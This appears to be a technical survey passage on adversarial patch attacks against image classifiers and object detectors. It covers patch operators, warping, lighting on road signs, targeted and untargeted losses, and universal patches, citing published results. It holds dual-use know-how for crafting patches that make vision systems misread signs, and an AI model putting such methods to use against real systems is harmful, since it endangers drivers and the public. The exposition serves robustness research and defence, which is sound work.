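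Clipping can matter much more than this for object detectors, which locate and label the objects in an image. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, criticise DPatch, a 2018 attack, for never clipping its patches. They measured its effect on the detector YOLOv3 by mean average precision (mAP), a detection-quality score from 0 to 100. The score was 55.4 without a patch, 9.2 with an unclipped DPatch and 39.6 with a clipped one. Their own attack lowered it to 0.25 unclipped and 13.8 clipped.

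Clipping probably explains only part of the difference between these runs. The unclipped patches stayed in the top left corner at a fixed size, while the clipped ones appeared at random positions and varied in angle, size and brightness.

### Warping the patch before pasting

A camera rarely sees a sticker upright and at its original size. Brown and colleagues therefore gave their operator two more inputs, a transformation and a location. The operator first rotates or scales the patch, then places it in the image. With $t$ for the whole change of geometry, including the placement, the usual formula is

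$$x' = (1-t(m))\odot x + t(m)\odot t(p)$$

The mask has to undergo the same transformation as the content, or the hole would have a different shape from the patch that fills it.

The order of rotation and placement affects where the patch ends up. If an attacker rotates a patch by 90 degrees around its own centre and then places it 50 pixels to the right of the image centre, it ends up 50 pixels to the right. If the attacker places it there first and then rotates the whole patch layer by 90 degrees around the image centre, it ends up 50 pixels above or below the centre.

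To warp a patch, software maps each output pixel to a point in the original patch. That point usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation averages the four nearest pixels, giving more weight to closer ones.

Suppose the 2×2 patch in the example moves half a pixel to the right. Each new value is the average of two neighbours in the same row, so the second row of the mask changes from 0, 1, 1, 0 to 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5. The patch now has soft edges and touches three columns instead of two. The pixel at its left edge should be half patch and half background, which gives $0.5 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$.

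The formula gives a different answer if the array $p$ contains zeros around the patch. Interpolation mixes these zeros into the edge and lowers the patch value from 1.0 to 0.5, and the soft mask then halves it again. The result is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.55$, a dark seam that a real sticker wouldn't have. Warping the product $m\odot p$ as a single array avoids the seam, as does extending the patch's edge colours outwards before the warp.

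Rotation and scaling within the image plane can't reproduce the view of a sticker from the side. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, rotate and shift a flat patch in three dimensions, project it through a simulated camera, and then insert it into the image. Attack success fell steeply once the patches were turned about 60 degrees away from the camera, and by 70 degrees it was zero in almost every case. The likely reason is foreshortening, since a flat patch at 60 degrees appears only half as wide. Optimising the patches for wider angles extended their working range but did not remove the cutoff.

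### Before or after resizing and normalisation

Before most models receive an image, software resizes it and then normalises it by subtracting a fixed mean from each colour channel and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. A sticker in front of a camera enters the image before both steps, but an attacker with access to the model's input can paste a patch after them.

For normalisation, the order makes no difference as long as the attacker normalises the patch too:

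$$\frac{A(x,p,m)-\mu}{\sigma} = A\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\frac{p-\mu}{\sigma},m\right)$$

A normalised patch can be inserted into a normalised image with the same operator because the weights $1-m$ and $m$ add up to 1 at every pixel. The limits on the patch's pixel values have to be normalised too. With the values commonly used for ImageNet, the red channel has a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229, so the range from 0 to 1 becomes −2.12 to 2.25. Code that clips a normalised patch to $[0,1]$ restricts the attacker to original red values between 0.485 and 0.714, and makes the model look more robust than it is.

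Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels, so the order of patching and resizing can change the threat model. Suppose a system shrinks a 448×448 image to 224×224 by averaging each block of 2×2 pixels. A 64×64 patch that lines up with the blocks becomes a 32×32 patch. If it starts one pixel further to the right, it fills 31 columns of the small image and half-covers one more on each side. The patch now affects 33 columns, and a guarantee for patches of at most 32×32 pixels no longer applies.

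### The gradient through the operator

To improve a patch, an attacker with white-box access needs the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to $p$. Let $g$ be the gradient of $J$ with respect to the finished image $x'$. For plain replacement, $x'_i = (1-m_i)x_i + m_i p_i$, so $x'_i$ changes by $m_i$ times any change in $p_i$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p_i} = g_i\, m_i, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \nabla_p J = m\odot g$$

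The gradient is $g_i$ under the patch and zero everywhere else. The gradient for an additive perturbation has the same formula, with $\delta$ in place of $p$, so code for the two attacks can look almost identical. They differ in the starting point and in what the attacker clips.

A warp needs one more step. For a fixed transformation, interpolation computes weighted averages, so a matrix $W$ can represent it. If the software warps the product of mask and content, then

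$$x' = (1-Wm)\odot x + W(m\odot p), \qquad \nabla_p J = m\odot (W^{\top} g)$$

The transposed matrix $W^{\top}$ sends each image pixel's gradient back to the patch pixels that contributed to that image pixel, using the same weights. In the half-pixel example, suppose the gradients at the three touched pixels of the second row are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1. The left patch pixel contributed half its value to each of the first two, so its gradient is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times (-0.2) = 0.1$. The right patch pixel's gradient is $0.5 \times (-0.2) + 0.5 \times 0.1 = -0.05$. To reduce the loss, the attacker darkens the left pixel and brightens the right one.

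Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) rely on this property in *ImageNet-Patch*, a set of ready-made patches for testing classifiers. They rotate and shift each patch, paste it, and pass the gradient back to the untransformed patch. Because every update changes the same original array, an attacker can combine gradients from many random positions and angles. Clipping inside the operator can interrupt the gradient, because a value clipped to 0 or 1 doesn't respond to a small change in the patch.

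### Partly transparent patches

The replacement formula also works with mask values between 0 and 1, which then represent opacity. At an opacity of 0.25, a pixel takes a quarter of its value from the patch and three quarters from the original image. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (2021) extends the yes-or-no mask of *LaVAN* in this way and reports that the result is easier to optimise. One likely reason is that the attacker can now adjust the mask with gradients too:

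$$\nabla_m J = (p-x)\odot g$$

Where the patch and the image have the same value, changing the opacity has no effect, and this gradient is zero.

Transparency limits the attacker's control. The change at a pixel is $m_i|p_i - x_i|$, which can't exceed $m_i$, so a patch with an opacity of 8/255 stays inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball of that radius. Allowing transparency adds no images to $S(x)$ if the attacker can already put any opaque content in the same region, because blending two values between 0 and 1 gives a value in the same range, which an opaque patch could produce directly. A defence that withstands every opaque patch in a region therefore withstands every transparent one there.

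An attacker might still prefer transparency because it makes a large patch less obvious. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (Fendley, Lennon and colleagues, 2020) optimised the content and the mask together, with a penalty on average opacity. On ResNet-50, the large transparent patches generally performed better than smaller opaque patches with the same "obtrusiveness" score.

Fendley and colleagues compute their score by dividing the sum of the mask values by the patch's area. Taken literally, this formula gives every opaque patch a score of 1 whatever its size, so the comparison presumably holds total opacity equal. On that reading, a 100×100 patch at 25% opacity matches an opaque 50×50 patch. People may not find the two equally noticeable, and Fendley and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tied the score to human perception.

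### Rendering patches on real road signs

Realistic rendering also has to account for lighting. The *REAP* benchmark (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) fits a digital patch to the angle and lighting of each of 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs. Each sign has its own transformation, so the attacker controls the patch's content but not how it appears in the photograph.

To account for the sign's angle, software traced its outline and found four reference points, which determine a perspective warp. Triangular signs have only three usable points, so they got a simpler warp. People then checked every annotation and corrected the errors.

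The software adjusts the patch's lighting by replacing each patch value $p$ with $\alpha p + \beta$, where $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the photographed sign and $\alpha$ is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. On a sign where these percentiles are 0.2 and 0.7, a black patch pixel becomes 0.2 and a white one 0.7. The attacker can't produce anything darker or brighter, so the lighting step in effect limits the patch's content, and the limit varies from photograph to photograph. After adjusting the lighting, the operator warps the patch and mask together with bilinear interpolation and then pastes the result, and every step is differentiable.

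Hingun and colleagues compared this benchmark with a simple digital test of the kind common in earlier work. The simple test puts a drawn sign at a random place on a background photograph and rotates it by up to 15 degrees, but does not adjust the lighting. In both tests, the attacker had white-box access and made one patch for each of 11 sign shapes and sizes. The table shows the percentage of previously detected signs that the detector missed or misclassified once they carried a patch. The small patch measures 10×10 inches, and the large one is two 10×20-inch rectangles.

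| Detector | Small patch, simple test | Small patch, realistic | Large patch, simple test | Large patch, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 | 96.4 | 83.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained on patches | 43.9 | 5.1 | 98.8 | 53.6 |
| YOLOF, trained on patches | 73.4 | 12.7 | 98.9 | 64.3 |
| DINO, trained on patches | 22.6 | 0.1 | 52.7 | 4.3 |

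The simple test gives higher success rates than the realistic benchmark in every row, and it does not show which signs are vulnerable. With the small patch on Faster R-CNN, it gives nearly the same rate for octagonal signs (97.5%) and small diamond-shaped ones (99.9%), while the realistic benchmark gives 27.7% and 89.1%. Changing the range of rotations in the simple test also moved the success rate by 20 to 40 percentage points for many signs.

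Rendering can't explain the whole gap, because the simple test also uses drawn signs instead of photographed ones. A separate experiment kept the photographs and changed only the rendering. Under attack, Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 53.2 with full rendering, 49.9 when the patch was only shifted and scaled to fit the sign, and 39.3 without the lighting adjustment. For YOLOF, the scores were 47.4, 46.0 and 30.6. The lighting adjustment therefore matters much more than the exact shape of the warp, probably because an unadjusted patch has far more contrast than anything else on the sign.

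Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed. That seems reasonable for small patches made for a whole class of signs, but the large patch still defeated all three ordinary detectors more than 80% of the time. The large patch would cover about 37% of a 36-inch stop sign, compared with 9% for the small patch.

The renderer is an approximation. To test it, the researchers photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, and compared the photographed patches with rendered ones. The best lighting method had a typical error of 0.110 per pixel value, or about 28 steps on the 255-step scale of an image file, which is more than three times the budget of 8/255 common in work on small perturbations. The method uses a single $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each sign, so it can't reproduce a shadow that covers only half the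 sign.

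## Untargeted and targeted goals written as losses to minimise

An attack's success depends only on $\hat{y}(x')$, the label the model predicts for the patched image $x' = A(x,p,m)$. An untargeted attack succeeds if $\hat{y}(x') \neq y$, and a targeted attack succeeds if $\hat{y}(x') = t$ for a chosen $t \neq y$.

Zhang and colleagues use a set of labels that are acceptable to the attacker. If $T$ is this set, the targeted and untargeted conditions both become $\hat{y}(x') \in T$. For the 1,000 ImageNet categories, $T$ has 1 member in a targeted attack and 999 in an untargeted one. Models that return more than one label, such as object detectors, need other conditions.

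### Goals in between

Real attackers may want something between these extremes. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *Group-based Robustness*, give the example of an attacker who tampers with speed-limit signs to make cars brake suddenly. The attack succeeds if the sign is classified as one that requires an immediate stop (stop, no entry or no vehicles) or as a speed limit at most half the real one. The set $T$ of classes that meet the attacker's goal has three members for a 20 km/h sign and seven for a 120 km/h sign.

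Neither standard test fits an attacker who wants to make a car brake. An untargeted test counts a 120 speed-limit sign read as 100 as a success, although that would hardly slow the car. If the target is "stop", a targeted test counts a sign read as "no entry" as a failure, even though the car still brakes.

Lin and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of several traffic-sign classifiers, changing only the random starting weights. Across the copies, robustness to the braking attack was at most weakly correlated with untargeted robustness, targeted robustness or ordinary accuracy. This suggests that untargeted robustness is a poor guide to which copy would best resist the braking attack, though the attacks made small changes to every pixel, so the result may not apply to patches.

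Some goals don't fit the formula. Lin and colleagues also describe burglars who must pass a face-recognition check as three different bank employees. That condition concerns several images at once, so a set of labels for a single image can't express it.

### From a yes-or-no condition to a loss

The most direct loss is 0 if the attack succeeds and 1 if it fails:

$$J_{01}(x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{y}(x') \in T \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

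Minimising this 0–1 loss is exactly what the attacker wants, but its gradient doesn't show which pixels of a failed patch to change. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the predicted label, so the loss is flat and its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. At the boundary between two labels, the loss jumps and the gradient doesn't exist. Random search doesn't use gradients, but it has a similar problem because every failed patch has the same loss.

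Attackers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, which changes gradually as the model's scores change. The common choices use the logits $z = f(x')$ or the softmax probabilities $q$. Some attacks also use values from inside the model, such as a transformer's attention weights.

| Surrogate | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\mathrm{CE}(z,y) = \log q_y$ | $\mathrm{CE}(z,t) = -\log q_t$ |
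| Probability | $q_y$ | $-q_t$ |
| Margin | $z_y - \max_{k\neq y} z_k$ | $\max_{k\neq t} z_k - z_t$ |

The margin is the gap between two logits, and it is negative exactly when the attack has succeeded. The one exception is a tie, which Zhang and colleagues count as a success and some other papers don't. The margin also extends to any set of acceptable labels:

$$J_T(x') = \max_{k\notin T} z_k - \max_{k\in T} z_k$$

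With $T = \{t\}$, this is the targeted margin from the table. With $T$ containing everything but $y$, it is the untargeted one.

One of the two losses that Lin and colleagues propose, MDMAX, is a close relative. It compares every unacceptable label with the best acceptable one and adds up the amounts by which the unacceptable ones are ahead:

$$J_{\mathrm{MDMAX}}(x') = \sum_{k\notin T} \max\!\Big(0,\; z_k + \delta - \max_{j\in T} z_j\Big)$$

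Here $\delta$ is a tiny constant that rules out ties. The loss reaches zero exactly when the attack succeeds.

The alternative is to run a separate targeted attack for each label in $T$, which usually finds more successes but takes much longer. Lin and colleagues compared the two approaches on a face recogniser, using an attack that changes only a region shaped like a pair of glasses, the closest of their tests to a patch. With 50 acceptable identities, the separate attacks took 846 seconds per batch of 64 images, and MDMAX took 15 seconds. Depending on the identities, the two new losses succeeded between 0.30 and 1.21 times as often as the separate attacks. An attacker who uses the faster losses can therefore lose most of the successes, and a defender who tests only with them may overestimate the model's robustness.

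### Why the signs differ between papers

Some papers minimise a loss and others maximise an objective, so the same attack can appear with opposite signs. Mądry and his co-authors maximise the cross-entropy on the true label, which is the same as minimising $-\mathrm{CE}(z,y)$. Brown's group maximise the log-probability of the target, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy on it, as Pintor and colleagues do. The margin in Zhang and colleagues' paper is the negative of the one in the table, so it grows as the attack gets closer to success.

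Pintor and colleagues note that their targeted loss becomes an untargeted one if the attacker replaces the target label with the true label and reverses the sign. Both changes are necessary because replacing only the label makes the model more confident in the true label, and reversing only the sign makes it less confident in the target label.

Some printed formulas also have sign errors. Karmon and colleagues define an objective to maximise, but the update rule in their algorithm subtracts its gradient, which would make the objective smaller. Khanal and colleagues repeat this update rule seven years later. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) minimise their untargeted losses but print the targeted cross-entropy loss as the log-probability of the target, without the minus sign needed for minimisation. The attacks in these papers work, so the code presumably has the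 right signs. Anyone implementing a formula can check its sign by raising the target's logit by hand and seeing whether the loss goes down.

### A worked example

Suppose a model with three classes returns the logits (2.0, 1.0, 0.1). Class 1 is the true label and class 3 is the target. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities of about 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099.

The gradients of the two cross-entropy losses follow from the softmax formula. Here $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

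$$\frac{\partial \log q_y}{\partial z_k} = \mathbf{1}[k=y] - q_k, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log q_t)}{\partial z_k} = q_k - \mathbf{1}[k=t]$$

A descent step subtracts the gradient. If the attacker could change the logits directly, a step of size 1 would have these effects:

| Loss | Value before | Gradient | Logits after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | −0.417 | (0.341, −0.242, −0.099) | (1.659, 1.242, 0.199) |
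| Targeted cross-entropy | 2.317 | (0.659, 0.242, −0.901) | (1.341, 0.758, 1.001) |
| Untargeted margin | 1.0 | (1, −1, 0) | (1.0, 2.0, 0.1) |

The untargeted cross-entropy step lowers the score of the true class, class 1, and raises the other two scores in proportion to their classes' probabilities. The targeted step raises the score of class 3 and lowers the other two. This moves class 3 from third place to second, but class 1 still has the highest score. The margin step lowers the score of class 1, raises that of class 2 by the same amount and leaves that of class 3 unchanged. After the margin step, the model predicts class 2, so the untargeted attack has succeeded.

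The margin step does so well partly because it is longer. If both untargeted steps had the same length, the cross-entropy step would close the gap between classes 1 and 2 almost as fast, at a rate of 1.36 compared with 1.41.

The gradients of the probability losses point in the same directions as those of the cross-entropy losses, but their lengths are multiplied by $q_y$ or $q_t$. In the example, the gradient of $-q_t$ is (0.065, 0.024, −0.089), about a tenth of the targeted cross-entropy gradient. If the target had a probability of 0.0001, the gradient of $-q_t$ would be 10,000 times shorter than the cross-entropy gradient, and an attacker with a fixed step size would make almost no progress. The choice makes no difference to a random search, because $q_y$ and $\log q_y$ always put two images in the same order.

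In reality the attacker changes pixels, and the numbers in the table act as weights on each logit's own pixel gradient:

$$g = \sum_k \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k}\, \nabla_{x'} z_k$$

For the untargeted cross-entropy loss, $g = 0.341\,\nabla z_1 - 0.242\,\nabla z_2 - 0.099\,\nabla z_3$. The mask removes everything in $g$ outside the patch. Changing the patch pixels usually affects all the logits at once, so the attacker rarely gets exactly the step in the table.

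### When cross-entropy prefers a failure

A negative margin means success, but no single value of the cross-entropy separates successes from failures. If the true class has a probability above 1/2, it is the most probable class, so the attack has failed. If its probability is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, some other class has a higher probability, so the attack has succeeded. Between these values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With 1,000 classes, this range runs from 0.001 to 0.5.

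*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) uses this to show that the best image by cross-entropy can fail to fool the model even when another available image would succeed. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker could produce two images. For image A, the model gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09, and each of the remaining eight 0.10. For image B, it gives the true class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51.

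The model still classifies A correctly but misclassifies B. The cross-entropy on the true label is 2.21 for A and 0.71 for B, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A and fails. The margin is 0.095 for A and −0.040 for B, so an attacker who minimises the margin chooses B and succeeds.

This can also happen with an actual classifier. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example of a three-class linear model in which the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy leaves the predicted label correct, while another perturbation of the same size changes it. Both examples come from work on small perturbations, but the argument concerns only the model's outputs, so it also applies to the images a patch attacker can produce.

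Very confident models cause a different problem. The first entry of the untargeted cross-entropy gradient is $1 - q_y$, which vanishes as $q_y$ approaches 1. With logits of 20, 10 and 1, it is only 0.000045, and rounding errors can obscure such a small value during backpropagation through a deep network. The margin's gradient is still (1, −1, 0). Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, examined 19 models trained to resist attacks and found that both underconfidence and overconfidence made the measured robustness inaccurate.

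Using more than one loss is a sensible precaution. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for testing robustness, includes one attack that uses cross-entropy and another that uses a ratio of logit differences, according to *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025).

### Why LaVAN works on the logits

Karmon and colleagues combine both aims in one loss. *LaVAN* minimises

$$J(x') = z_s - z_t$$

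where $s$ is the source class, meaning the label the model predicts for the clean image. The patch has to lower the original label and raise the target together.

They use logits because this "decouples the outputs for the different classes", which they say speeds up convergence. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so raising any logit lowers the probability of every other class. The gradient of $q_t$ therefore involves all the classes, while the gradient of $z_s - z_t$ involves only classes $s$ and $t$. In the worked example, the latter is (1, 0, −1), and it stays the same however confident the model becomes.

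The drawback is that a third class can end up with the highest logit. Suppose class 2 in the example had started with a logit of 1.5 instead of 1.0. A step of size 1 gives (1.0, 1.5, 1.1). The loss is now −0.1 because the target's logit is higher than the source's, but the model predicts class 2. The targeted margin is still positive, at 0.4, and the next step to minimise it would lower class 2's logit.

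Karmon and colleagues' algorithm seems to allow for this, because it pushes down the highest-scoring class instead of always pushing down the source class. But if the highest-scoring class is chosen again at each step, the two halves of the update cancel once the target scores highest. The patch would then stop improving, although the algorithm is supposed to continue until the target's probability reaches a chosen level, 90% in their experiments. Their code must handle that case differently, perhaps by going back to the source class.

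### How the two goals are related

Every successful targeted attack with $t \neq y$ is also a successful untargeted attack, because the model no longer predicts $y$. The converse is false. After the margin step in the worked example, the model predicts class 2, so the untargeted attack succeeds but a targeted attack with $t = 3$ does not.

An untargeted attack on an image is possible exactly when a targeted attack is possible for at least one wrong label. If some $x'$ in $S(x)$ gets a wrong label, the attacker can choose that label as the target, and $x'$ is then a targeted success. Conversely, as just proved, a targeted success for a wrong label is also an untargeted success.

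Robey and colleagues turn this into a method of attack. The order of two minimisations doesn't matter, so

$$\min_{x'\in S(x)} \Big(z_y - \max_{k\neq y} z_k\Big) \;=\; \min_{k\neq y}\; \min_{x'\in S(x)} \big(z_y - z_k\big)$$

The left side is the minimum untargeted margin. The right side has a separate problem for each wrong class, and the attacker keeps the lowest result. If that result is negative, the attack succeeds. If it is positive, no successful image exists, provided the attacker solved every problem perfectly, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. This method matched AutoAttack on robust CIFAR-10 models, where each image has nine wrong classes, but on ImageNet it would require 999 optimisations per image.

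Xiang and colleagues built PatchGuard to withstand untargeted attacks, reasoning that these are easier to launch and therefore harder to defend against. A defence that stops every untargeted attack also stops every targeted one, whereas a defence that only prevents images from being classified as "toaster" may still allow any other misclassification.

Success rates can differ greatly between untargeted and targeted attacks. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) attacks classifiers by drawing thin, solid-coloured rectangles over the image. The attack uses only the model's scores, and it minimises $q_y$ when untargeted and $-q_t$ when targeted, where $y$ is the model's prediction on the clean image. The table gives its success rates on ResNet-50, in per cent, alongside those of three other attacks. Each attack covers a nominal 1% of the image and can make up to 10,000 queries.

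| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 92.8 | 31.8 |
| IMPACT | 90.0 | 38.4 |
| Patch-RS | 88.2 | 10.8 |
| TPA | 51.0 | 7.6 |

STROKE is the strongest untargeted attack here, but IMPACT is the strongest targeted one, so the ranking of attacks depends on the goal. For STROKE, the perturbation set also differs between the columns, because Gupta and colleagues used rectangles 24 pixels long for its untargeted attacks and 6 pixels long for its targeted ones.

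A patch made for one target can also cause other errors. Pintor and colleagues applied their ready-made targeted patches to models trained on attacked images. These models lost about as much accuracy as ordinary models did, but they almost never predicted the target. Pintor and colleagues conclude that the patches affect these models only in the untargeted sense.

That conclusion holds for these particular patches, which Pintor and colleagues optimised on three other, ordinary models. A patch made for one of the robust models might well reach its target. Each patch also hides about 5% of the image, so some of the errors may simply come from covering the object.

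### Drift in untargeted attacks

Aiming at a particular wrong class can help an untargeted attacker, even though a targeted attack is logically harder. Tariolle and Yger studied score-based attacks that try only to lower the probability of the true class. This loss falls whichever wrong class gains probability, so successive changes may favour different wrong classes, and any one of them may take a long time to overtake the true class. Tariolle and Yger call this class drift.

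Their remedy is to run the attack in untargeted mode for a few iterations, find the leading wrong class, and then switch to a targeted loss for that class. Any wrong label still counts as a success.

The experiments used changes of at most 8/255 per value, not patches. Square Attack, one of the attacks tested, changes square regions, but it keeps to the same limit. On ResNet-50, with 100 images and 10,000 iterations, the switch raised the success rate of the SimBA attack from 43% to 70%, and that of Square Attack with a cross-entropy loss from 81% to 94%. Choosing the target at random was much worse than having no target, with success rates of 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack.

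The margin loss appears to solve the same problem without a switch, because it always compares the true class with the highest-scoring other class. With 15,000 iterations, Square Attack succeeded 85.0% of the time with cross-entropy, 98.0% with cross-entropy and the switch, and 98.7% with the margin loss, with or without the switch.

However, the switch didn't help Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, and lowered its success rate on the classifier VGG-16 from 49% to 41%. The switch also made no significant difference on two models trained to resist attacks. Tariolle and Yger point out that they tested only with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and that drift may matter less with fewer classes.

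The explanation does not depend on the perturbation set, so patch attacks that minimise $q_y$, such as STROKE, may drift too. Rerunning STROKE with a margin loss would be a simple test. Any gain could appear only on the harder models, since STROKE already succeeds on every VGG-16 image.

Schwinn and colleagues found that untargeted attacks on their 19 models produced only a limited number of different wrong classes. If an untargeted attack that follows the strongest competing class fails, it may have searched towards the wrong few classes, and a targeted attack on another class might still succeed.

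### What a success rate counts

Karmon and colleagues show how much an attack's success rate depends on the definition of success. They made patches for single images, with no limit on the pixel values, and scored the same results in three ways. The model predicted the target class with at least 90% confidence in 79% of cases, predicted it with any confidence in 91%, and predicted a class other than the source in 98%.

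Pintor and colleagues report three figures together. For $N$ test images, with $x'_i$ the patched version of image $x_i$,

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x_i)=y_i], \quad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x'_i)=y_i], \quad G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x'_i)=t]$$

$C$ is the clean accuracy, $R$ the robust accuracy and $G$ the targeted success rate. $R$ is hard to interpret without $C$. A robust accuracy of 60% indicates serious damage if the clean accuracy was 90%, but almost none if it was 62%. $C$ and $R$ don't determine $G$, because a wrong answer may or may not be the target.

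Images that already belong to the target class inflate $G$. Suppose a test set has ten classes of equal size and the model classifies every image correctly. A blank sticker with no effect then scores a targeted success rate of 10%, because a tenth of the images were already in the target class. Leaving those images out removes the problem and ensures that every targeted success is also an untargeted one, which requires $t \neq y$. A paper should also leave out images that the model mistakes for the target before the attack, or at least report how many there are. Pintor and colleagues exclude the target class when they optimise a patch but apply the finished patches to all 5,000 test images. With 1,000 classes, this adds only about 0.1 percentage points.

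The choice of target matters far more. Karmon and colleagues tested patches for 14 targets, with pixel values limited to the normal range. On pictures of bananas, the patch for "baseball" succeeded 98% of the time and the patch for "volcano" 6%. They suggest that classes with a distinctive local texture, such as baseballs, fit into a small patch more easily than classes that depend on the overall shape of a scene. The same model can therefore look defenceless or safe depending on whether a paper reports only its best target or only a hard one. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing a random target for each image, but the resulting average may hide very vulnerable classes.

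Papers also differ in which label the attacker has to change. Karmon's and Gupta's groups use the model's prediction on the clean image instead of the true label. The two are the same when the model is right. But if the model mistakes a cat for a dog and a patch makes it predict "cat", the attack counts as a success even though the patch has corrected a mistake. Testing only on images that the model classifies correctly prevents this.

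## Patches for one image or for many, and fixed, random or worst-case placement

The definition of an attack must specify what the attacker knows when making each choice, as well as the perturbation set $S$ and the loss $J$. The attacker may see the image first and make a patch for it, or may make a single patch to use on images not known in advance. The attacker may also choose where the patch goes or have to leave its location to chance. In the formulas, these differences determine whether the minimum over the attacker's choices is inside or outside an average.

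### One image or many

An image-specific attacker makes a new patch for each image $x$. Over a collection of images, the attacker's average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{(p,m)\in S} J\big(f(A(x,p,m))\big)\Big]$$

An attacker with a universal patch chooses one pair $(p,m)$ and applies it to every image, so the minimum moves outside the average:

$$\min_{(p,m)\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[J\big(f(A(x,p,m))\big)\Big]$$

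In an untargeted attack, $J$ uses each image's own true label in both formulas.

The second value is never lower than the first, so the universal attacker never does better. The image-specific attacker could always use the best universal patch on every image and get the same result, and can switch to another patch wherever one works better. Two images and two patches are enough to show a gap:

| | Patch A | Patch B |
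|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | fools the model | fails |
| Image 2 | fails | fools the model |

The image-specific attacker puts patch A on image 1 and patch B on image 2 and succeeds 100% of the time. The universal attacker must use the same patch on both images and succeeds 50% of the time. Choosing between A and B at random for each image doesn't help, because each image has an even chance of getting the wrong patch.

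*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) proves the same inequality for small changes to every pixel. The proof requires only that both attackers choose from the same set, so it also applies to patches. The paper also includes intermediate cases, in which two images share a perturbation, then four, and so on. Each time two groups merge, the attacker has fewer options, so the attack can't get stronger.

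Another of their results doesn't carry over so easily to opaque patches. A universal perturbation of zero leaves every image unchanged, so the model can't perform better under an optimal universal attack than under no attack. An opaque patch can't leave every image unchanged, because no single content matches the pixels it replaces in all of them. In principle, every universal patch in $S$ could improve the model's performance, unless $M$ includes an empty mask.

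A perturbation made for one image can be much smaller than a universal one. Mummadi and colleagues attacked a model that labels each pixel of a street scene, and tried to make it output a different scene of their choosing. An image-specific perturbation needed changes of roughly 3 steps on the 255-step scale, while a universal one needed about 20. Their explanation is that an image-specific perturbation can weaken the edges of the real scene as well as add features of the false one, while a universal perturbation can only add features. A universal patch does erase what it covers, but it can't adapt its content to the object beside it.

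Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, tested image-specific and universal patches on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Image-specific patches of 8×8 pixels raised its error rate from 9.7% to 100%, while a universal patch raised it to 74.8%. Part of the difference may be because only the universal patch had a target class.

### When images compete for one patch

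A universal patch has to work on many images, but the patch content that works best differs from image to image. Mummadi and colleagues point out that cross-entropy handles this conflict poorly in untargeted attacks. The loss has no upper limit, so an attacker who maximises its average can gain more by making the classifier extremely wrong on a few images than by making it slightly wrong on many.

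Suppose one patch lowers the probability of the true label to 0.000001 on one image out of four and leaves it at 0.9 on the other three. Its average cross-entropy is 3.53. A second patch lowers the probability of the true label to 0.2 on all four images and gives a wrong label 0.6. The second patch fools the model on every image, but its average cross-entropy is only 1.61. An attacker who maximizes average cross-entropy therefore chooses the first patch, which fools the model on only one of the four images.

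They fix this by capping the loss on each image at $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61. The first patch then averages 0.48 and the second still averages 1.61, so the attacker picks the second.

The difficulty of making a universal patch also depends on which images the average includes. A patch for any photograph in ImageNet must work on very different subjects, while the road-sign patches in the *REAP* benchmark each had to work only on signs of one shape and size. A patch for a single stop sign has a narrower target still, but it must work across many images because the car's camera records the sign from many distances and in different light. Truly image-specific attacks suit someone who can edit a file after seeing it, not someone using a printed sticker, which can't change from one frame to the next.

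### Averaging over positions and angles

Expectation over transformation extends the average from images to the ways a patch can appear in them. Let $r$ stand for one random draw of position, rotation and scale, and let $A_r(x,p)$ be the image with the patch warped and pasted accordingly. Brown and colleagues choose the content that minimises

$$\min_{p\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\ r\sim R}\big[-\log q_t(A_r(x,p))\big]$$

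where $X$ is a set of training images, $R$ is a distribution over draws and $q_t$ is the probability of the target label. The attacker no longer chooses the mask. Chance decides it after the patch is finished, so the content has to work wherever the patch lands.

The attacker can't compute this average exactly, so at each step they sample some images and draws, average the gradients and update the patch. The result holds only for the range in $R$. For example, Brown and colleagues advise readers who print their sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

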